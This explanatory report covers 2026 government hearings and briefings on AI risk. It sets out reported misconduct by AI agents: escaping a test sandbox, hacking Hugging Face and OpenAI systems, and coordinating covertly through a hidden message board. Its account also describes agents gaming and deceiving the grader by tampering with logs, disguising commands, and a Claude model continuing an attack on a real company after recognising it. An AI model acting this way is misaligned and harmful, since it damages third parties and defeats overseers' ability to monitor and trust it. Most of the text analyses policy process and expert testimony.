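# Emergency Sessions on AI Risk: How Expert Testimony Shapes What Officials Treat as Dangerous

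## Emergency sessions on AI and the events behind them

An emergency session on artificial intelligence (AI) is a hearing, briefing or meeting that officials call at short notice because someone has reported a new danger from an AI system. Legislators and regulators can seldom examine such a danger themselves, so they have to ask people who can before deciding whether to restrict anything. Many of those people work for the companies that build the systems or rely on those companies for access. Officials called most of the 2026 sessions in response to a short series of events between July and September, which began when software agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems.

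### Sessions, measures and outcomes

A hearing is a formal committee session with named witnesses, who sometimes testify under oath, and a public record. In a closed briefing, experts inform officials privately, without sworn testimony or a public record. In a regulator's meeting, experts speak to an agency that already has legal powers over a product or company, so it may be able to act without a new law. Most sessions end without an emergency measure, which is a binding restriction that officials impose faster than normal procedure allows, usually for a limited time. Examples include moratoriums, suspensions and urgent orders.

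When officials write letters, give interviews or ask for hearings about AI, they show attention to the issue but don't restrict companies. A proposed law goes further, but companies can legally ignore it until it is passed and in force. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action in a single week of September, and that one of them promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. None of these calls obliged an AI company to change anything, and Solender described federal lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

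In early August the US government set up a security review of advanced models before their release, but companies could choose whether to take part, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks. Both steps were voluntary, and OpenAI could end its own pause, so neither was a restriction in force.

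Three technical terms come up constantly. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. One model can drive many agents at once, each a separate run of the same software with its own task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The incidents of that summer did not amount to loss of control, because staff eventually shut the agents down, but they are why officials began to hear the phrase so often.

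### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack computer systems. In each task, the agent must exploit a named flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet connection. The sandbox's only outside connection was to Artifactory, an internal store from which agents could install software packages.

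The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the agents rarely gave up. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these unsolved tasks left a request for help in Artifactory, written in directory names. Other agents replied. They also discovered that they could make Artifactory send internet requests for them. On 10 July one agent collected and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public view. Over the next two days agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator access to several server clusters. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

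Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Monitoring at OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, raised an alert three days later, on 19 July. OpenAI's staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents passing messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what that meant. They had Artifactory rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests.

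OpenAI then invited in METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

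METR also changed the account of why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models did so to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents hardly needed them, because within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer by swapping the target program for an easier one and tampering with logs and the grading itself. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version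 of the scorer never checked how the agents obtained their flags.

The correction matters to officials because, for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe, studying the examiner in order to deceive it is more troubling than stealing answers, which is ordinary cheating. A committee that had met in late July would have heard only about the stolen answers. However, although METR saw agents disguise some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts, they did so only on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, added in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

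The investigation is quite reliable on the agents' conduct during one week in July, because the team had some 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It is much less reliable on anything outside that week. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigation did not cover the invasion of OpenAI's own network, the company's safeguards or its planned repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's word on those. There was too much material for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that its wish not to scare companies off future investigations had affected its judgement calls in drafting.

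People who accepted the facts drew opposite conclusions from them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya compared the alarm to a "Covid hoax". Irwin (2026) reported both remarks in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

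### Further incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which the company described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open.

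The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of that test, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

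Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). The open connection supports that view, since these models did not have to break out of anything. But that view is also the more comfortable one for Anthropic, and it fits the Opus runs least well. The company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

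On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as another message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had not announced it.

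By then a little over six weeks had passed since OpenAI's first disclosure, and most of Washington was on holiday or campaigning. Irwin asked around Congress in the first days of September and found no committee preparing to hold a hearing on the break-in soon. Yet the break-in looked like an obvious candidate for what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that moves a problem up the political agenda. It had a named victim, dated logs and an outside investigation.

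### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic changed the mood. He announced it on X on 8 September, after three years working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". The post had more than 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

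This was a quite different kind of evidence from METR's. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, including what they said in private, and did not disclose a new incident. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which partly answers the suspicion that such warnings are a sales pitch, although he still held a stake in OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise" and noted that nobody was claiming the danger was imminent. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon.

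Still, the post prompted a reaction in Congress that the logs had not. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included members who are not often prominent in debates on AI. One Republican asked for a special session, which the Speaker of the House refused. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, suggested two reasons for the reaction. Coverage of Hugging Face and the other incidents, together with people's own experience of using agents, had made it respectable to talk about loss of control, and Coxon spoke just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If that is right, the break-in did work as a focusing event, but slowly, and it took a person speaking out for it to have that effect. The account is plausible but can't be tested, because nobody can observe how Congress would have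 reacted in September without the events of July.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published four days later by the head of Coxon's former employer, gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which models improve. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had shown a degree of misalignment that would have been catastrophic in a more capable group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, whereas Amodei's forecast describes a particular kind of attack within a year, so it can be tested much sooner.

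Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not ask for a halt to training. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Coordination among rivals was harder because competition law might forbid it without government help.

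Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and said the next day that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, responded scornfully that if the unreleased models were that frightening, the companies should slow down and stop pretending to need permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits. Sacks had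 a point that a company acting alone doesn't need permission, but Amodei would answer that slowing alone does little if the others keep going.

Trump dismissed the alarm. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He allowed that there could be guardrails, and when a reporter asked later that day whether he was minimising the risks, he replied, "I'm not downplaying", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of chip designer Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump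 will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Those remarks combine two claims, that the danger is not real and that slowing down would hand the lead to China. A person could believe the second while thinking the danger entirely real. Speaker Mike Johnson came close to this position when he agreed that AI needed some safety measures but opposed a moratorium because of China. Judging something dangerous and acting on it are different decisions, and expert testimony may influence one without influencing the other. When experts warn of something officials have never seen, what determines whether officials treat it as dangerous, and what determines whether they act?

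## How a session is called and its witnesses chosen

Experts can't testify until an official with the power to convene a session calls one. In the US Congress, the process usually starts with an incident that prompts a member to ask for a session. A committee chair or party leader grants or refuses the request. If it is granted, committee staff find and invite witnesses, and if a witness declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. In August and September 2026, many members of the House of Representatives asked for sessions on AI, but none of their requests got past the Speaker.

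### From incident to request

Political scientists have long tried to explain why some incidents start this process and others don't. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently, and that legislators act when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable mood coincide. He called such a moment a policy window, and it tends to close quickly. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but somebody still has to have a proposal ready, and leaders have to want it. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined focusing events more strictly as sudden, relatively rare events that are harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and that officials learn of at about the same time as the public. He found that they affect the agenda more when organised groups are ready to use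 them.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It did little visible harm to ordinary people, though, so it was persuasive mostly as a sign that greater harm might follow. The first House members to ask for a session, a group of 19 Democrats, made this argument in a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were serious in themselves and might also be a "canary in the coal mine". They asked for open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and the public would also hear from independent experts. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat. They also raised the threat of mass unemployment, which was unrelated to the break-in. People often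 attach an older concern to a new event because the event may be their best chance of getting a hearing on it.

But 19 members of the minority party can't schedule a hearing. The Next Web reported that Congress had so far responded to the incidents with several letters, a request for a briefing and a bill with no chance of passing, but had held no hearing and issued no subpoena.

More requests followed in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. On the same day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, notified Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating OpenAI's part in the break-in. Five days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader,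 demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

These members had different powers. Hawley chairs the disaster management subcommittee, so he could open an inquiry himself. Schumer leads the minority and could only demand action. Luna belongs to the majority but still needed its leaders to agree.

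Meanwhile, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was collecting signatures for a letter that asked much more of Johnson. According to Axios, he wanted the House to return at once and stay in session until Congress had advanced AI safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats had signed by 16 September. That is roughly half the party's House members.

### The Speaker's refusal

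The decision was Johnson's because, as Speaker, he largely controls the House's calendar. The power of chairs and leaders to decide whether a session or vote takes place is called agenda control. Johnson gave his reasons in two television interviews on 13 September and at a news conference two days later.

One reason Johnson gave CNN was that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China, which would endanger every American. He also argued that nobody knew what to enact. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports him saying that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than they were to understand the technology. CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* quotes him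 telling reporters that if he summoned the whole House that day, "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". Finally, he said that the companies could regulate themselves and didn't need the government to tell them to slow down.

On the China point, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries noted that the companies' own chief executives had acknowledged the need to slow down. That weakens Johnson's argument but doesn't refute it, because executives might accept a slower pace for everyone and still fear losing ground to Chinese rivals.

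Johnson's critics disputed that Congress lacked ideas. "We have legislative proposals ready," said Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who added that only willpower was missing. She had written one of the proposals with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the "kill switch" bill. In Kingdon's terms, Johnson thought Congress lacked a proposal, while Trahan thought it lacked the political will.

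Both had a point, because bills existed but there was no agreement on any of them. Some Democrats wanted to ban superintelligent AI, while others wanted only to make companies report dangers. The companies were divided too. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks under way in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups, who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

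Trahan, Lieu and two other members of the House's AI caucus said voluntary audits by the developers weren't enough. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, later asked whether anyone could trust companies to restrain themselves while preparing some of the biggest share sales in history.

Johnson's argument from ignorance is a good reason not to pass a law within a week but a poor reason not to hold a hearing, since committees hold hearings largely to find out what they don't know. He was answering Liccardo, who wanted legislation, and Luna, whose special session might have led to it, but not Casar and Ramirez, who had asked only for testimony. Supporters of the Liccardo letter came closer to separating the two questions when they said that reasonable people could disagree about how to regulate AI but not about the need to act, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls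 on action*. But they were still talking about legislation. Johnson gave up one way of finding a solution when he refused to convene members, though he told NBC that he would recall them for a vote "if we had a solution".

Johnson could have found the time. On 16 September he cancelled the last votes of the week and sent members home for more than six weeks, until after the November midterm elections. He promised to bring them back on 48 hours' notice if the Senate passed certain other bills. CBS News had just described two bills moving through the Senate, one on college sports and one on construction permits. AI may not have been the main consideration, though. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, had just forced the House to take up articles of impeachment against the defence secretary, and the early departure delayed that until November. Johnson called it "ridiculous" to suggest that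 this was his motive. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican who objected to the cancellation without mentioning AI, counted at least 63 voting days the House had cancelled since the start of that Congress.

Johnson proposed a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the AI companies, and a version of it took place over lunch at the White House on 29 September. The guests included Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Afterwards Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, and praised a statement of principles that the industry had drawn up. His control of the agenda therefore affected whom officials heard from as well as whether the House met. Casar and his colleagues had wanted executives to testify under oath alongside independent experts,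 but at the lunch the executives spoke without an oath or a public record.

In the Senate the same day, for example, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought to pass a bill creating a federal board with power to set binding safety standards. He asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill immediately unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Any senator could have blocked the bill, but Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee and was working on a rival bill with the Senate majority leader, so he had a say in what might replace it. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should come back before the election if there was a "catastrophic event" and otherwise take up AI afterward, which implied that the break-in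 was not serious enough to interrupt the campaign.

AI affects security, energy, finance and employment, and because a different committee oversees each, it was easier for leaders to do nothing. On 24 September Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a select committee, a panel set up for a single subject (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request two weeks earlier. The committee's chair would have the authority and time to call sessions on AI. But the chair would presumably still come from the majority party, and earlier working groups on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

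### How the parties pick witnesses

Once a chair agrees to a hearing, committee members and their staff list possible witnesses. Members of the majority can suggest names, but the chair decides whom to invite. Since 1970 the rules have allowed the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Members may look for a range of views or for people who will support a view they already hold.

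A House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025 shows how predictable testimony can be. The hearing dealt with preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws on AI. All three Republican witnesses argued that it should, while the Democrats' side argued for keeping state safeguards, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). The witnesses came from think tanks and a university, so a list of their employers would have looked fairly neutral. Darrell Issa, the chair, said it might be the last hearing before the subcommittee began work on a bill.

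*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on whom committees invite. It covers 74,082 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses by employer into 18 types. Staff of government agencies were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations, trade associations and farm businesses together supplied 17%, think tanks and universities 8%, and labour unions 2%. About a fifth as many people testify now as in the late 1970s, so the choice of each witness matters more than it did then.

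Ban and colleagues also used transcripts of House hearings from 1997 onwards to count how often witnesses chose words associated with analysis, as opposed to anecdote or personal experience. Agency staff and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and private citizens and religious groups among the lowest. The gap was modest. Witnesses spoke about 1,900 words on average, and over that length an official used 32 more analytical words than a citizen did. The measure captures only style, so a witness who is confidently wrong can score well on it.

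One study used House hearings about legislation to test its main argument, that committees look for analysis when it suits the majority party. When a hearing had no bill attached, committees invited larger shares of agency staff, researchers and corporations. When there was a bill to promote or defend, they invited more witnesses in total and a larger share from unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose support or opposition helps members judge the bill's chances.

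When the president belonged to the other party, the share of agency staff fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by about two points, or roughly a fifth. The drop in agency staff occurred mainly on subjects the president treated as priorities.

The third test bears most directly on Johnson's remark that Congress is less qualified than the companies. From 1972 Congress had its own advisory body on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which a new Republican majority in the House abolished in 1995. The committees that had relied on it then called fewer outside scientists, even though they had lost their in-house advice. The study compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most with the rest. In those two, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% and stayed lower for the next few years. The study's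 explanation is that finding a good scientific witness takes staff who already know the field. The comparison rests on only two committees, and the same reform cut staff throughout the House, so losing the office may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that Congress is partly responsible for its own lack of expertise on technology, and that a committee without expertise is also worse at choosing experts.

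An emergency session after an AI incident would often have no bill attached, and in September 2026 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. If the historical pattern holds, the committee holding such a session would favour agency staff, academics and companies over unions and membership groups as witnesses. This is an extrapolation, because Ban and colleagues tested this pattern on hearings about legislation, not investigations.

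Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and that industry supplied ten of sixteen, but her list of witnesses has 21 names. She places eight of them purely in the technology industry, including Altman, Amodei and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. Three more worked in both industry and research, and two had left the industry. The remaining eight were academics, media executives and lobbyists, and one state official. The technology industry had the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong unless one also counts everybody with a past or partial connection to it.

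More interestingly, Leach follows what happened to witnesses' claims. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At a later hearing Richard Blumenthal, the chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Blumenthal also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, although two researchers who testified, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one. Leach interprets this as industry influence. She may be right, but the senators could have picked up the same ideas elsewhere, and she did not compare their views before and after the hearings.

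### What each witness knows and wants

Company staff know the most about an incident of this kind because their employers own the models, logs and internal messages. A chief executive may not know the details, as OpenAI's mistaken first account of the break-in showed. For a question about negligence, it makes sense to swear in the head of the company, who can answer for its decisions. To learn what the agents did and why, a committee would do better to ask for engineers and documents.

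The companies also have the most to gain or lose. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied regulatory capture, in which an industry steers policymakers towards an outcome that serves it at the public's expense. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups about how companies try to influence policy.

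In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel of company influence. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten the influence of company money and computing power on academics, and nine the selective release of information. Seven pointed to the status that officials grant to technical experts and famous executives. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy, and they worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to shut out competitors.

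A former congressional staffer in that study said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have all the figures and their critics can only lose. The staffer also described former senior officials who testified for a cryptocurrency exchange and mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. A committee has difficulty telling the two apart because both come from the same knowledgeable person.

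The counts need some caution because the interviewers showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered, and deliberately excluded people then working at companies that develop general-purpose AI. The counts therefore reflect what informed outsiders believed in early 2024. Some of what they described still seemed to be happening in September 2026. The Wall Street Journal's reporters wrote that OpenAI and other companies welcomed oversight in public but sometimes warned privately against rules they considered too burdensome. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in language close to Kingdon's that the policy window was open for now and that the company intended to use it.

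*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 249 instances of such influence. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Johnson used all three in September. The frequent use of these arguments in such cases does not show that they are wrong, and the one about China in particular needs an answer on its merits.

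Former employees can describe what colleagues say in private and how a company behaves under pressure, but only up to the day they left. They are freer to speak than current staff, although some still hold shares. Opponents tend to attack their motives. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that give to liberal causes, and Coxon replied that the decision to leave was his own. The accusation could not settle whether Coxon was right, since his colleague Evan Hubinger had publicly confirmed the main point. One policy adviser told the Journal that this was the first time most politicians had heard from an AI researcher, although senators on Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard from several, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, at a 2024 hearing devoted to insiders. Few members of Congress sit on any one subcommittee, which limits how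 many hear its testimony.

Academics bring research methods, knowledge of the field's history and usually no direct stake in a product. But they rarely have access to unreleased models, and many depend on companies for funding or computing power. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, examined how members of Congress questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more with these witnesses, especially those from think tanks, using their questions to make political points. Republicans did so more than Democrats and asked fewer analytical questions, particularly of university scholars.

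Independent evaluators come closest to combining inside knowledge with outside judgement. METR could correct OpenAI's account because it had read the agents' logs. But evaluators have inside access only when a company grants it, so a witness from such a group would have a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledged feeling that pressure when it drafted its report. Committees could reduce it by demanding the underlying records directly.

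Campaigners seldom know much about an incident that isn't already public, but they often know the proposed laws better than anyone else present and can say who would support or oppose them. They gain members, donations and influence when officials adopt their view of the danger, even if that view plays it down. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group backing Trump's AI agenda, dismissed the September calls for regulation as "naked political activism". Campaigners are most useful once there is a bill, which is also when committees have tended to invite groups with large memberships. In the first days after an incident, a committee would learn more from an evaluator and an engineer.

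### When a witness declines

Most people invited by a committee are eager to come, according to Ban and colleagues. Those with the most to lose may be reluctant. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, invited Huang to testify. She wanted to question him about Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. He had said that there was no evidence of smuggling and that the Chinese military didn't want his chips. Warren told the hearing that Huang had refused to testify but gave no reason, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

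Warren had no good way to make Huang testify, because Senate committees normally need the chair's agreement or a majority vote to issue a subpoena, and her party had neither. The minority's right to call its own witnesses is therefore worth much less when the witness is powerful and doesn't want to appear. She put her question instead to Mr Feith, who had worked on Trump's National Security Council until the previous year, and he said he was very worried about the chips. Senators heard an informed critic's opinion, but Feith could not tell them what Nvidia knew about where its chips had gone, and they could not test Huang's claims by questioning Huang.

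Huang was willing to meet politicians elsewhere. Warren pointed out that he had travelled to China with Trump on Air Force One. On 29 September he attended the White House lunch and then appeared before reporters with Trump and Johnson.

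## Sworn hearings, closed briefings and what each lets officials learn

House Democrats asked for sworn public hearings on AI in August 2026 but didn't get them. On 5 October the New York City Council held a similar hearing, where it questioned four AI companies and several former industry researchers. By then some senators had heard from experts in a closed briefing, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed the United Nations Security Council.

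The format of a session affects who comes, how long officials can question them and whether anyone can check the answers later. Supporters of closed sessions argue that privacy makes officials and witnesses candid, while supporters of hearings argue that an oath and an audience make testimony reliable, because a witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution and someone watching may recognize a false statement. The sessions of 2026, and a few from 2023, give each argument only modest support.

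| Session | Oath | Speakers and time | Secret material | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Yes | 106 speakers in ten hours | No | Video, transcript and documents |
| Sanders's briefing for senators, 16 September 2026 | No | Three experts in one hour | None known | What participants told reporters |
| House Oversight roundtable, 16 April 2026 | No | Executives, academics and business users of AI | No | Remarks made in front of reporters |
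| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | No | Three company heads and the member states | No | Public speeches |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, autumn 2023 | No | More than 150 experts in nine sessions | No | Written statements, attendance lists and a policy roadmap |
| Classified Senate briefing, 11 July 2023 | No | Defence, intelligence and White House officials | Yes | Almost nothing |

### The hearing in New York

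Julie Menin, the Speaker of the City Council, convened its members as a Committee of the Whole so that all 51 could take part. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported that they had last met this way in 2022. City officials billed the hearing as the first of its kind in the world, but a Senate subcommittee had held six in 2023 and 2024.

Menin had to push to get the companies to attend. Meta agreed early, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after her office warned that they could face subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok chatbot, didn't respond to requests. The Council then subpoenaed it, requiring Musk or another representative to testify. The company instead sent a letter saying it wanted to work with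 the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

New York's councils have rarely issued subpoenas. In 2023 several members wanted to compel testimony from the police department, which had repeatedly missed oversight hearings, but the Council never did so, according to City & State (2026). Menin was in a much stronger position than Elizabeth Warren had been when Jensen Huang of Nvidia declined to testify, because Menin led the body that could issue the subpoena. SpaceX still did not agree to testify until two days after the Council announced that it would ask a court to enforce the subpoena, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*.

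The companies that came on 5 October chose whom to send, and none sent its chief executive. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Google and Meta also sent policy staff. Only Anthropic sent someone who runs technical work, Logan Graham, whose team tests models for dangerous abilities.

The companies' critics included Jacob Coxon, who appeared voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video under subpoena. Turner had already told reporters that he planned to attend, but a subpoena can be useful even to a willing witness. If a former employer complains that the testimony broke a confidentiality agreement, the witness can point to the subpoena.

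*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin's office also announced witnesses from the city's technology office, cyber command, consumer protection department and emergency management office. These officials would have to carry out any new city law or deal with the effects of an attack, and congressional hearings on AI seldom include people with those duties. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, also testified.

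The Wall Street Journal's Dugan reported that the schedule had 14 panels. The company representatives sat together on one panel, so members could put the same question to all four. But the ten-hour recording averages less than six minutes per speaker, including questions. Members also asked about topics ranging from weapons to swarms of agents that break into computer systems, which left little time to pursue any one incident.

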